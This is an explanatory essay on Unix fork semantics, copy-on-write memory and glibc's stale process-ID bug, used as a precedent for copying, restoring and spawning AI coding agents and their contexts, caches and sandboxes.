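# Unix fork and its safety bugs as a precedent for forking AI agents

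## What the fork call does to a Unix process

A running program on a Unix system calls fork to create a near-exact copy of itself. The copy starts at the same point in the same code, with the same data in memory, and the two then run separately. Unix is a family of operating systems that started at Bell Laboratories in 1969, and both Linux and macOS follow its design. Command shells, web servers, databases and the Chrome browser all use fork. In *A fork() in the road*, Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues (2019), who want the call gone, cite a count of 1,304 software packages for Ubuntu Linux that use it, 7.2% of the total.

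Copying a running program is harder than copying a document because some parts of the program can't safely exist twice. Programs that mishandled those parts have reused numbers that were supposed to be unique, frozen while waiting for a lock that nothing could release, and written the same output twice. Developers can now also duplicate running AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, together with the software and files that carry its state. Since an agent is partly made of ordinary running programs, the experience with fork is an obvious place to look for a precedent.

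### Processes, threads and the kernel

A program is a file of instructions on a disk, and a process is a running instance of that program with its own memory. Two people using the same text editor on one machine share a program, but each has a separate process. In *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, the paper that introduced Unix to most of the world, Ritchie and Thompson called the complete state of a running program an image and defined a process as the execution of an image. The image includes the contents of memory, the status of open files, the current directory (the folder where the program looks for files by default) and the values in the processor's registers, which are small storage cells, one of which holds the position of the next instruction.

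The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control over the hardware. An ordinary process has to go through the kernel to reach the disk, the network or another process's memory. It does this by making a request called a system call, and fork is one of these. The kernel keeps a table of all the processes on the machine and gives each one a number, the process ID. A user can stop a runaway program by giving the kernel its process ID.

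A thread is a sequence of instructions being executed inside a process. Early Unix processes had only one thread each. A modern process may have dozens running at once in the same memory, which makes the process much harder to copy correctly.

### One call, two returns

The short C program below omits the opening lines that load the standard libraries. The function `getpid` returns the ID of the process that calls it, and `printf` prints a line to the screen, replacing each `%d` with a number.

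```c
int main(void) {
    printf("start: process %d\n", getpid());
    int r = fork();
    if (r == 0) {
        printf("child: process %d\n", getpid());
    } else {
        printf("parent: process %d, child %d\n", getpid(), r);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

It is a trimmed variant of the first example in a textbook chapter, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau's *Interlude*. In the run printed there, the first process had the ID 29146 and the second 29147. With those numbers, the program above prints this:

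```
start: process 29146
parent: process 29146, child 29147
child: process 29147
```

The program prints three lines, although no single pass through the code can print more than two. At first there is only process 29146, which prints the first line and then calls fork. The kernel creates process 29147, gives it memory with the same contents, and starts it at the point where the call to fork is about to return. The "start" line appears only once because the new process doesn't go back to the top of the program.

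The call now returns twice, once in each process. In the old process, the parent, it returns 29147, the ID of the new one. In the new process, the child, it returns 0. Each process stores the result in its own copy of `r`, because the two no longer share a memory. The next line tests `r`, and the two processes take different branches.

Fork returns the child's ID to the parent because a parent may have many children and needs to identify each one, for example to wait for a particular child to finish. A child has only one parent and can get that parent's ID from the kernel at any time. Fork therefore returns 0 to the child, which is enough to distinguish it from the parent because 0 is never a child's ID. If the kernel can't create the process, because it lacks memory or the user has reached a limit, fork returns -1 to the parent and creates no child.

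The last two lines can appear in either order because the kernel determines which process runs first, as the *Interlude* chapter explains. On another run, the child's line may well come before the parent's. If the order matters, the parent can call `wait`, which holds it until a child has ended.

If a programmer deletes the test on `r`, both processes continue with identical work, because nothing in the copied memory marks the child as a child. Only the code that called fork receives the return value. A library the program set up earlier, such as a random number generator, doesn't receive it, so by default the library behaves the same way in the child as in the parent.

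### Exec, and the two uses of fork

Fork only creates another process running the same program. To run a different program, a process calls exec. According to the Linux manual's *exec(3p)* page, exec will "replace the current process image with a new process image". This gives the existing process new code and data rather than creating another process. According to Ritchie and Thompson, the process keeps its open files and current directory.

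The shell, the program that reads typed commands, uses the two calls together. When a user types the name of a command, the shell forks, the child calls exec to become the command, and the parent waits. When the child ends, the shell prints its prompt again. Between the fork and the exec, the child is still running the shell's code and can change its own settings. For example, if the user has asked for the output to go into a file, the child closes its connection to the screen and opens the file in its place. The command then writes to the file without needing any special code to do so.

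Programmers fork either to run a different program or to start a second line of work in the same one, as the official standard notes. The difference matters a lot for safety. In the first case, exec soon wipes the copied memory, so the problems of having two copies have little time to do harm. Open files survive exec, along with the problems they bring. In the second case, the child keeps running with everything it inherited. Forking an agent so that both copies continue from the same point is an example of the second case.

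### The rule and its exceptions

The POSIX standard specifies what Unix-like systems must do so that programs can be moved between them. Its current edition is POSIX.1-2024. The page on the call, The Open Group's *fork*, requires the child process to be "an exact copy of the calling process" and then lists the exceptions.

Early documentation listed almost no special cases. The *fork(2)* entry in the UNIX Programmer's Manual for Seventh Edition Unix, from 1979, gives the return value as "the only distinction" between the two processes, and adds that they share the files already open. This can't have been quite complete even then, since the process IDs also differed. Forty years later, Baumann and colleagues counted 25 special cases in the POSIX edition of the time. The list grew because Unix added features such as timers, message queues and input that proceeds in the background, and somebody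 had to decide what happened to each at a fork.

POSIX doesn't group the exceptions, but together with the basic rule they fall fairly naturally into four classes.

| Class | What the child gets | Main members |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | its own version, the same as the parent's at the fork and separate afterwards | private memory; file descriptors (the numbered handles on open files); current directory |
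| Shared | a second route to the same thing | open file descriptions (the kernel's records behind those handles); message queues; open semaphores (counters that processes use to take turns) |
| Dropped | nothing | pending signals; alarms and timers; process-owned file locks; background input and output; every thread but the one that called fork |
| Made new | a fresh value | process ID; the record of which process is its parent; CPU-time counters |

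Parent and child have the same POSIX-defined process characteristics, except for those the fork page lists as exceptions. The Open Group specifies that, for private memory, the child sees every change the parent made before the fork, and neither sees changes the other makes afterward. The kernel applies this rule to all private memory regardless of content, so the child gets any password, half-finished line of output or random number generator state stored there. Most of the bugs mentioned at the start arise because the kernel cannot distinguish data that is safe to duplicate from data that is not.

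The parent and child share mostly what the kernel keeps outside the process. The child gets its own handle on an open file, but both handles refer to the same record, which includes the current position in the file. If the child reads a hundred bytes, the parent's next read starts a hundred bytes further on.

Dropped items are mostly claims, requests or deliveries that belonged to the parent. The clearest example is a signal, a short notice to a process such as the interrupt a user sends by pressing control-C. According to the Open Group's notes on the call, a program should be able to treat fork as instantaneous. A signal sent before that instant was meant for the parent, because the child didn't exist yet, so the child starts with no pending signals. The same reasoning seems to fit the other dropped items, though the notes don't apply it item by item. If a parent has set one alarm, copying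 the setting would produce two. A process-owned file lock lets one process at a time use a file, so it would be useless if forking gave it a second holder.

Fork must give the child new values for some attributes that can be neither copied nor left out. Every process needs a unique ID, so the child gets its own. The child's CPU-time counters, which record how much processor time it has used, start at zero because it has not used any yet.

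The class an item belongs to is partly a matter of choice. POSIX permits parent and child to share a directory stream, which is a program's running position in a list of files, or to have one each. On Linux they have one each, according to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page. Programs can also move an item from one class to another. POSIX.1-2024 added a flag, `FD_CLOFORK`, that keeps a chosen file descriptor out of the child, and Linux lets a program mark regions of memory that the kernel must blank in the child or leave out. Problems can arise when one mechanism depends on items in two classes. If a lock between threads is held during the fork, the child gets a locked copy because the lock is stored in memory, but fork may have dropped the thread that would have unlocked it.

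### Why Unix copies everything

The term "fork" is older than the practice of copying a process. Conway took it from the forks in a flowchart in *A Multiprocessor System Design* (1963), which described a machine with several processors. His FORK was an instruction "with two successors". After a `FORK 200` at location 100, the machine would carry out the instructions at both 101 and 200. He claimed no great novelty, and a footnote lists other machines that had the same operation under names such as BRANCH and SIMU. The instruction duplicated the small set of register values that mark a program's place in its work, while the two paths continued to share the same memory.

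Project Genie, a time-sharing system at the University of California, Berkeley, had a fork call in the mid-1960s. Ritchie and Thompson later said that it was essentially the call they implemented in Unix. Baumann and colleagues quote this claim but correct it on an important point. In Genie, the child shared its parent's memory by default, much like a modern thread, though the parent could give it a different memory instead. The Unix call always copied the parent's memory, which Genie had no facility to do.

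Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, suggests that Unix has fork as a call separate from exec mainly because it was so easy to add. The first Unix ran on a PDP-7, a small computer with two terminals attached and one process for each. Only one program fitted in memory at a time, so the system already had routines for writing a process out to disk and bringing another in. To create a new process, Thompson and Ritchie only had to enlarge the process table and use those routines to write out the current process as an extra copy. The call took 27 lines of assembly code. A single call that created a process and started a new program in it would have been considerably more work, because exec did not yet exist as a call.

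Almost as soon as fork was introduced, users found that `chdir`, the command for changing the current directory, had stopped working. Before fork, the command ran in the one process attached to the terminal and changed that process's directory. Now the shell ran it in a child process, which changed its own copy of the setting and then ended, leaving the shell's directory unchanged. The fix was to have the shell carry out `chdir` itself, without forking. A second problem took longer to notice. The position in an open file was also stored inside the process, so fork copied it, and one command could overwrite the output of the command before. This was fixed by moving the position into a table outside the process, so that parent and child shared it instead of having separate copies.

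So nobody worked out in advance which parts of a process the new process should get. Copying everything took little work, and the exceptions came later, some in response to bugs.

People who duplicate a running agent are in much the same position, since copying all of the saved state is again the easy choice. The agent's text and files can be copied, but its connections and accounts lead to outside services that both copies will go on using. Its half-finished actions belong to only one of the two, and each copy needs its own identity. If the developers don't decide which of these four classes each part belongs in, the way the copying tool works will in effect determine it.

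## What a running agent consists of, and what current tools copy

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop show the wrong delivery dates. Twenty minutes later the agent has read a dozen files and traced the fault to a time-zone error. It has corrected one of the two files that need changing, started a test copy of the shop, and opened a ticket in the team's bug tracker, but it hasn't run any tests yet.

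The developer now wants a second agent to carry on from the same point. No copying tool reaches all three places involved: the developer's machine and the model provider's servers, which each hold part of the first agent's state, and the bug tracker, which holds the ticket.

### The parts of an agent

The language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets them, and running an agent doesn't change them. Most coding agents use weights that stay on the provider's servers and serve many customers at once. The model keeps no memory of an agent between steps. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes the remote model as stateless, meaning that each request has to contain everything the model needs. Two agents can therefore use the same weights without affecting each other.

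The context is the text in each request, which consists of the instructions, the developer's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls. The finding about time zones exists only in the context. The framework, the program that runs the loop, assembles this text, sends it to the model, carries out the tool calls the model returns and adds the results. Claude Code, the coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes the history to a file on the user's disk, according to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*. This file can be copied like any other text file.

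Each request repeats nearly all of the one before. Model servers therefore cache their work on the earlier text and reuse it when a new request begins with the same words. A diagram in *Agentic sessions grow through reuse and branching*, from the model-serving project vLLM, divides requests into a reused beginning and a new part. If the server discards the cache, the next step is slower and costs more, but the agent loses no information.

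The framework also has its own task state, such as the next step, the actions the user has approved and the jobs scheduled for later.

The workspace files are the code and documents the agent works on, including the file it has just corrected. The test shop is a live tool process, and some of its data, such as the contents of a test customer's basket, may exist only in memory.

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that give the agent access to services. They are often stored in environment variables, which are named values that a process passes to the programs it starts, or in the settings of command-line tools. Anthropic's release notes, *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026), mention special protection for the settings of `gh` and `glab`, the command-line tools for the code-hosting services GitHub and GitLab.

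Finally, the agent uses accounts at outside services. The ticket is a record in the bug tracker's database. The agent can reach it with a credential, but copying the developer's machine doesn't copy the bug tracker.

The framework and the tools don't always run in the same place. Ke notes that in SWE-agent and OpenHands, two systems for software work, the tools run in a sandbox (an isolated machine or container) while a separate program runs the loop. A copy of that sandbox would include the half-fixed code and the test shop, but not the conversation in which the agent worked out the cause.

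### Fork, restore and spawn

Forking the agent at minute twenty gives the developer a second agent with the same context, and both continue from there. Each has the time-zone finding and a record of opening the ticket, with one file left to fix. The developer might tell one to patch that file and the other to replace the shop's whole date library, then keep the better result.

Restoring returns an agent to a saved state. Suppose the framework saved the agent at minute fifteen, before the edit and the ticket, and the machine crashes at minute twenty. Restoring gives the developer one agent with fifteen minutes of history. The ticket is still in the tracker, but the agent's context has no record of it. If the developer restores the same state twice, or while the original is still running, the result is two agents with a common past, which is a fork even if the tool's menu labels it something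 else.

Spawning starts a new agent that receives only what it is explicitly given. The repair agent might spawn a helper with the message "write tests for delivery dates in three time zones". The helper can read the workspace but starts without the conversation, so it would have to find the time-zone error again unless the message explains it.

Deep Agents, a library from the software company LangChain, has a single setting that controls whether a helper is forked. According to LangChain's *mode*, the default value, "isolated", gives the helper only the task, while "fork" gives it the parent's conversation history.

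Of the three, restoring has the weakest connection to classic Unix. POSIX has no call that restores a saved process, although CRIU, a Linux tool, can do it.

### Three boundaries around the saved state

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 agent systems that save and restore state. It sorts them by recovery boundary, meaning the main state that a restore brings back. Five systems save the framework's state, four save the workspace, and three save the whole machine.

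LangGraph and CrewAI both save framework state. LangGraph runs an agent as a graph of steps and, if a developer turns saving on, makes a checkpoint after each round of steps. The checkpoint contains the messages, the intermediate results and the steps due next. A developer can resume from the latest checkpoint or branch off from an earlier one, and LangGraph then reruns everything after that point, including model and tool calls. CrewAI, which coordinates teams of agents, makes a checkpoint by default whenever a task finishes. After a restore, it skips tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete.

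Neither system's checkpoint includes workspace files or tool processes. In the delivery-date example, restoring a checkpoint would bring back the conversation and the list of remaining steps. The corrected file would stay as it was on disk, and the test shop might no longer be running.

Most systems that save workspaces are coding agents. Cline, for example, saves the complete workspace after file changes and terminal commands, using a hidden Git repository separate from the project's own. The user can then restore the files, the conversation or both.

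Restoring only the files is useful. Ke argues that agents need "rollback without amnesia", a way to undo what they did while keeping what they learned. With Cline, the developer could remove a bad edit and leave the time-zone finding in the context. But the conversation would then describe an edit that the files no longer contain.

Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves the workspace just before it writes to a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive. It skips files larger than 10 MB, and a rollback removes only the most recent turn of the conversation. Cline and Hermes generally don't copy files outside the chosen folder, software installed on the system or the memory of running processes.

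Some tools also miss part of the workspace. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Fork, Explore, Commit* that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files don't capture changes made by shell commands, such as `npm install`, which downloads code libraries into a project.

E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, has the widest boundary of the five systems that Wu and colleagues describe in detail. Its snapshot call briefly pauses a sandbox and saves its files and memory together, including running processes. The original then continues, and a developer can start several new sandboxes from the same snapshot. Each new sandbox would include the running test shop, with the items still in the test customer's basket.

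*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes E2B as saving files but not the memory of live processes. Wu and colleagues' account seems more reliable on this point because they describe the particular call and how it works. Guo and colleagues may have had an older feature in mind.

Guo and colleagues at NVIDIA built a system that copies an entire running container: its processes, threads, memory, files and internal network connections. An ordinary fork call copies only one process and one thread, but a tool session may have several processes that rely on each other's IDs and internal connections. Guo and colleagues warn that a complex tool would crash or deadlock if someone simply made it call fork. A tool for copying agents therefore has to copy the whole group of processes as one unit, which POSIX fork never had to do.

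Even a copy of the whole machine doesn't include outside services, which keep their current state. It also doesn't include the conversation if the framework runs on another machine.

### What "fork" means in current coding agents

In coding agents, "fork" usually means copying the conversation. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the same basis as Claude Code, a forked session gets a new ID and a copy of the original's history, while the original keeps its own ID and history. Anthropic warns, "Forking branches the conversation history, not the filesystem." If the developer forks the repair agent to try two solutions, both sets of edits go into the same folder unless someone separates them.

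This may surprise users, but it is quite close to a Unix fork, which doesn't copy the files on disk either.

Other products offer much the same thing. In Warp, a terminal program with built-in agents, a fork inherits the original's messages and context, and later messages on one side don't affect the other, according to Warp. cmux, a tool for running coding agents side by side, can fork sessions from agents including Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode, Pi and Hermes, according to its makers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also has a lighter kind of fork. *The Three Parallel-Work Primitives in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that `/fork` creates a lasting session with the full history, while `/side` opens a temporary conversation that can't edit files and disappears when the user closes it.

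A newer use of "fork" is for subagents, the helpers an agent starts for part of its work. Claude Code spawns an ordinary subagent with its own standing instructions, a task message written by the parent agent, usually the project's instruction files, and a summary of the state of the code repository. According to Anthropic, a forked subagent gets the parent's instructions, tools, model and entire message history. Its tool calls stay out of the parent's conversation, and only its final result comes back.

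Anthropic turned this on by default for interactive sessions in August 2026. Since then the model has been able to start a fork on its own, so a person no longer always decides whether to copy an agent.

Cost is one reason to fork. A fork's first request begins with exactly the same text as the parent's, so the model server can reuse its cache. According to Anthropic, this makes a fork cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, a design document for another coding agent, takes the same approach. Each fork's request consists of the parent's conversation, some placeholder results and the fork's own task.

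The saving depends on leaving the inherited text unchanged, so anything that tells the new agent about its different role has to come after that text. The inherited text can therefore mislead the new agent. In *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, Codex developer jif-oai noted that a forked subagent could see guidance meant for its parent before its own. The change let developers set separate hints for main agents and subagents.

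Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks for them, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. Whether they inherit the conversation history seems to depend on a setting called `fork_context`, which is listed in *root agent prompt*, a prompt file in an unofficial mirror of the Codex code. If neither the caller nor the subagent's role sets it, Codex passes on the history by default. Current versions may differ.

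In Claude Code, the model can start a fork in a separate Git worktree, a second working copy of the project, so that the fork's edits don't mix with the parent's. Approvals are harder to separate. A fork runs in the background, and its permission requests appear in the user's main session. If the user gives an answer that lasts beyond one tool call, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, so approving something for the fork may also approve it for the parent.

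When a user resumes a session that has ended, Claude Code restores any unfinished goal but resets its turn count and timer, much as fork resets a child's CPU-time counters. It also restores scheduled tasks that haven't expired, but not background shell commands, according to Anthropic. Restoring the scheduled tasks makes sense because the earlier run has stopped. After a fork, both agents keep running, so the same rule could run each task twice.

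The terms are still changing. In the summer of 2026, typing `/fork` in Claude Code started a forked subagent, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* at the time. By November, `/fork` normally copied the whole session into a new background session, and `/subtask` started the forked subagent.

### Quine: agents as Unix processes

Quine, which Ke released in March 2026, makes each agent a POSIX process. The agent's ID is its process ID. It receives its task as a command-line argument and its material through standard input, and it writes its answer to standard output. When it ends, it returns a number that indicates success or failure, as any Unix command does. A user can put an agent in a shell pipeline between ordinary programs such as `cat` and `sort`.

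The local part of Quine is a program of about 3,100 lines that holds the conversation in memory and sends it to a remote model. The model has four tools: `sh`, `fork`, `exec` and `exit`. When it uses `fork`, Quine starts a child agent with a new process ID and a new task. The child gets its own copy of the parent's environment variables and by default shares the parent's files.

The paper contradicts itself about whether a child inherits the parent's conversation. One passage says that the child inherits the parent's "context history", but the diagram of the same operation shows that part of the child's state as reset, and a later passage says that each child begins with an independent context. The child more likely starts without the parent's history. The abstract refers to fresh instances, and Ke presents `fork` as a way to divide up problems too large for one context, which would hardly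 work if every child started with the parent's full history.

On that reading, Quine's `fork` is a spawn, because it leaves out the copying of memory that defines the Unix call. Claude Code's forks copy only text and settings, but they are closer to Unix `fork` than Quine's is, even though Quine is the system built most closely on Unix.

Programs commonly keep access keys in environment variables. Even though a Quine child starts with an empty conversation, it would get any keys the parent has there, whether or not its task requires them.

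Ke demonstrated `fork` by giving an agent only eight turns to search 1,000 files for one with unusual contents. The agent started ten children, some of which started their own, for a total of 36 sessions on three levels.

The `exec` tool deals with a different problem, a nearly full context. It clears the conversation but keeps the process ID, the environment variables, the open file descriptors and, by default, the task. Before using it, the agent writes its progress into environment variables or files. In one run on a long text, the agent went through this cycle nine times. Ke offers these runs as evidence that the design can work, and does not claim that it outperforms other systems.

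### The parts beside their Unix counterparts

Quine's agents match Unix processes closely because Ke designed them to. Agents in general match less closely, and two of their parts have no real counterpart in a Unix process.

| Part of the agent | Nearest Unix counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | program code, which several processes can share | usually on the provider's servers, outside the user's control |
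| Context | private memory | plain text, which people and other programs can easily read and edit |
| Model server's cache | **none** | belongs to the server; affects only speed and cost |
| Framework's task state | registers that mark the next instruction, plus private memory | frameworks often save it only between steps |
| Session ID | process ID | still identifies the session after the agent has stopped |
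| Workspace files | files on disk, which fork doesn't copy | some agent tools do copy them |
| Live tool processes | other processes the parent has started, which fork doesn't copy | a snapshot of the whole machine can include them |
| Credentials | environment variables, private memory or files | every copy gives access to the same outside account |
| Accounts at outside services | **none** | POSIX governs the connection to a service, but not the service's own records |

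## Memory: copied at the fork, private afterwards

The first Unix fork copied the whole process to disk. This was practical when one small program filled the machine's memory. Today a database may hold many gigabytes in memory, and when a program forks only to call exec, the child discards its copy almost at once. Modern kernels therefore use copy-on-write, which copies each piece of memory only when one of the two processes changes it.

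### How copy-on-write works

The kernel manages memory in fixed-size pieces called pages, usually 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each. Each process has its own page numbers, and the kernel keeps a page table for each process that maps those numbers to locations in physical memory and records whether the process may write there. The processor applies these entries whenever the process reads or writes memory.

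MIT's *Lab*, a programming exercise on copy-on-write, explains that fork creates a page table for the child, with entries that point to the parent's physical pages. The kernel then marks the entries in both tables read-only, even for pages the program can normally write to.

Both processes can now read the same memory. When one of them tries to write to a page, the processor finds that the page is marked read-only, stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel, an event called a page fault. The kernel determines that the page is read-only only because of the fork. It then makes a new, private, writable copy for the process that faulted, as Harvey Mudd College's *Lab 6* describes. The interrupted instruction runs again and succeeds. A child that calls exec immediately will probably have copied only one page, which holds the working data of the function it was running.

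Suppose a process forks with 4 GiB of memory, which is 1,048,576 pages of 4 KiB each. If the child writes to 1,000 of those pages, the kernel copies about 4 MB, roughly a thousandth of the total. Writing even one byte to a shared page copies the whole page. The parent's writes also cause copies, as long as the child still needs the old contents.

Fork also duplicates the parent's page table. According to the Linux manual, this and creating the kernel's record of the new process are the only overhead of the call itself. On a 64-bit PC each page-table entry takes 8 bytes, so the entries for 4 GiB take about 8 MiB, twice as much memory as the child's 1,000 pages.

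### Private and shared mappings

Copy-on-write saves memory, but neither process sees the other's writes after the fork. Apart from speed and memory use, a program gets the same result as if the kernel had copied everything.

"Shared" can therefore mean two things. Under copy-on-write, two processes share storage, but neither sees the other's changes. A program can also request memory in which changes are shared, using the call `mmap`. This call adds a region of memory, called a mapping, to the process, often with the contents of a file. Linux man-pages' *mmap(3p)* requires the program to choose between `MAP_SHARED` and `MAP_PRIVATE`, and the choice still applies after a fork. If a counter is 7 when the process forks and the child changes it to 8, the parent still reads 7 from a private mapping but reads 8 from a shared one.

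Changes made through a private mapping of a file don't reach the file, but changes that somebody else makes to the file afterwards may show up in the mapping. This behavior is unspecified, according to Linux man-pages' *mmap(2)*.

When two forked conversations work in the same folder, their contexts behave like private mappings and the folder behaves like a shared one.

### Sharing the model server's cache

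Model servers also use copy-on-write, which is a large part of why forking a context takes few resources. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, and reuses them for every later token. The server stores them in the KV cache.

This cache takes up 800 KB per token in OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023). A request of the maximum length, 2,048 tokens, needs about 1.6 GB. Servers at the time kept each request's cache in one unbroken stretch of memory and reserved enough for the longest possible text. In the existing systems Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20.4% to 38.2% of the cache memory held actual data. Two texts with the same beginning also couldn't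 share the cache for that beginning.

Kwon and colleagues' method, PagedAttention, splits the cache into equal-sized blocks that can lie anywhere in memory. Each text gets a block table, which works like a page table. They credit operating systems for the idea, and their vLLM server has a `fork` method that makes a new sequence of tokens from an existing one.

Take a context of 1,990 tokens on OPT-13B. With 16 tokens to a block, the typical size according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it fills 124 blocks and six of the sixteen places in another. The whole takes about 1.6 GB. When the context forks:

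1. The server gives the new branch a table with the same 125 block numbers and notes that two branches now use each block.
2. One branch produces a token, which belongs in the part-filled block. Because two branches use that block, the server copies it, at a cost of about 13 MB, and the branch writes into the copy.
3. The old block now has only one user, so the other branch can write into it directly.

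The 124 full blocks stay shared. Kwon and colleagues designed this sharing for generating several answers to one prompt and for beam search, a method that extends several candidate texts at once and drops the weaker ones. They did not have agents in mind. Sharing saved up to 55% of the cache memory in beam search.

PagedAttention has since become the standard way for servers to manage this cache, according to *GraniKV* (2026). Some systems can branch without copying any cached data. *GRACE* (2026), which picks advertisements, puts each generated token in its own block, so a new branch copies only block numbers and never has to copy a half-filled block.

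A forked agent's request usually reaches the server with nothing to show that it comes from a copy. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how the server still finds the text that requests share. The server computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each full block of tokens, using those tokens and the previous block's hash. It hashes each new request the same way and reuses the cached blocks that match, starting from the beginning. It does this whether the matching requests come from forks of one agent or from unrelated users.

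vLLM reuses only full blocks. In its documentation's example, with four tokens to a block, a request that matches the first ten tokens of an earlier one reuses eight. The second branch of the 1,990-token context would reuse 124 blocks and recompute six tokens in a new block. Full blocks don't change, so the branches can share them without copying them.

Reusing blocks doesn't change what the model writes, according to vLLM, but it does speed up the reply. Someone who sends a guessed text and gets an unusually quick reply could infer that another customer had sent it before. To prevent this, a request can include a "salt", an extra value that goes into the first block's hash and so changes that hash and all later ones. Only requests with the same salt can then share blocks.

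### Copying a live sandbox

Sharing the cache does not copy the agent's tools, such as a chip-design program with gigabytes of data loaded. The TimeTravelContainer system from Guo and colleagues copies running tools by applying the page-table method to the whole container. The copies also share each file until one of them writes to it.

Guo and colleagues tested forking with Innovus, a commercial program for laying out chips. They opened a design called Ariane133, which has 118,594 cells (the small standard circuits that make up a chip), and compared two ways to get a second working session. Saving the session to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds (11.4 to save and 75.1 to load). Forking the container took 1.03 seconds. Both times include waiting for the copy to answer a test query. For BlackParrot, a design about six times as large, saving and loading took 185.7 seconds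 and forking took 3.01.

An agent's whole job would speed up by much less than 84 times, because the tests replayed fixed tool commands without a language model, and Guo and colleagues note that wiring up the chip takes most of the time in the complete workflow. The gain was clearer with KLayout, a layout program that the existing method restarted for every check. Ten rounds of checks on a large design took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7, but on small designs the system was only about twice as fast.

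The memory saving shrinks as the copies change their data. Immediately after the fork, six BlackParrot sessions took 14.0 GB, against 50.1 GB for six sessions loaded from disk. After each had run some checks and made some edits, the figures were 40.9 GB and 62.4 GB, so the saving had dropped from 72% to 34%. With two sessions it fell to 24%, which is below the range of 31–72% in the paper's abstract. These programs read their large data structures far more than they change them, and a tool that rewrote most of its memory would save very little.

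*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) copies sandboxes for a different purpose, training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same tasks many times and the training favours what worked. At 4 GB per sandbox, 256 simultaneous attempts would need 1 TB of memory. The paper's copying tool, BunshinFork, uses an added kernel module to let matching processes in separate containers share pages copy-on-write.

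The memory test measured the total memory used by one environment from OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a desktop computer, and up to 16 forks of it. With 16 forks, BunshinFork used 10.0 GB. CRIU, the Linux tool that saves and restores processes, used 17.8 GB because it gave every fork its own full copy. AgentENV, which shares memory between small virtual machines, used 12.3 GB.

Each BunshinFork copy still added about 0.5 GB before doing any work, compared with 1.0 GB with CRIU. Huang and colleagues attribute the 0.5 GB to memory that a fork can't share, such as display buffers and the kernel's process records. BunshinFork closes connections to outside services rather than trying to duplicate them.

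### When a faithful copy is wrong

In all these systems, the copy is supposed to match the original exactly. An exact match can cause trouble because something true of the parent may be false of the child.

The process ID is a good example. The kernel gives the child a new ID, but if the parent has stored its own ID in memory, the child gets a copy of that old value. Most Linux programs reach the kernel through the GNU C library, glibc. According to the Linux man-pages entry *getpid(2)*, glibc versions 2.3.4 to 2.24 stored the process ID so that repeated calls to `getpid` wouldn't each need a system call. glibc's own fork function updated the stored ID in the child, but if a program bypassed that function and made the system call itself, `getpid` in the child returned the parent's ID.

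AFL is a tool that looks for bugs by feeding programs altered input. A discussion on Sourceware (2016), the site that hosts glibc's development, includes a complaint from the AFL project that calls such as `abort()` and `raise()` "will go astray" when the process ID is stale. A process uses these calls to send a signal to itself, so with the wrong ID the signal may go to another process.

The developers removed the stored ID in version 2.25. They judged this safer than possibly returning a wrong answer, according to release notes quoted in a change to Linux man-pages' *getpid.2*. An entry in Red Hat Bugzilla suggested that people still on Fedora 25, a Linux release with the older library, work around the problem by asking the kernel for the ID directly.

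Poettering (2017), in the bug report *glibc*, complained that the change slowed down systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux systems. He suggested keeping the stored ID and disabling it only when a program made one of the unusual calls. Carlos O'Donell, who handled the report, replied that a wrong ID is "fatal in many cases", so the library had to be right every time. Each thread had its own stored copy, and updating them all at the right moment had become very complicated. I think O'Donell's argument is stronger, because a slow lookup does less harm than a wrong ID.

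An agent's context contains many notes like this, written as sentences. Suppose a developer forks an agent while it is organising a workshop, and both copies carry on.

| Sentence in the context | In the parent after the fork | In the child after the fork |
|---|---|---|
| "The workshop is on 12 May" | true | true |
| "My session ID is 4417" | true | false |
| "I have reserved the room" | true | the room is reserved, but the parent did it |
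| "I am the only one working on this" | false | false |

Both agents can rely on the room being booked. But there is only one booking, and both have a record of making it, so either might reschedule or cancel it without checking with the other.

The last sentence is a worse problem than the stale process ID. The stored ID was still correct in the parent, so glibc only had to update it in the child. Forking an agent makes the sentence false for both agents, so a framework that informs only the new one leaves the old one working from a false statement.

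### What deleting a sentence leaves behind

glibc could correct a stale ID by overwriting one number, and Linux can blank a marked region of memory at the fork. Even then, anything the program has already made from the old value remains. Programs often use the process ID to make unique names for temporary files, as the getpid manual page mentions. A child with a corrected ID may still hold a file name based on its parent's.

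This problem is much bigger with a context. Suppose the framework deletes "I am the only one working on this" from the child's context. The only effect on the server's cache is that the server has to recompute part of it, because, as Kwon and colleagues explain, the stored keys and values for a token depend on all the tokens before it. If the sentence is 20 tokens long and comes after the first 500 of the 1,990 tokens, the server can reuse 31 full blocks, or 496 tokens. It has to recompute the other 1,474, although their wording hasn't changed. In a process, changing one byte requires copying at most one page. Once the server has recomputed those tokens, though, the cache holds no trace of the sentence.

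The text is harder to clean. A language model produces each token from a probability that depends on everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens, and the upright bar means "given". The agent wrote everything after the false sentence with that sentence as part of what it was given. It may have decided not to check the shared calendar for other people's changes, and then drawn up a plan that names the agent as the speakers' only contact. Deleting the sentence leaves the plan in place, and may make things worse by removing the assumption that would have shown why the plan is wrong.

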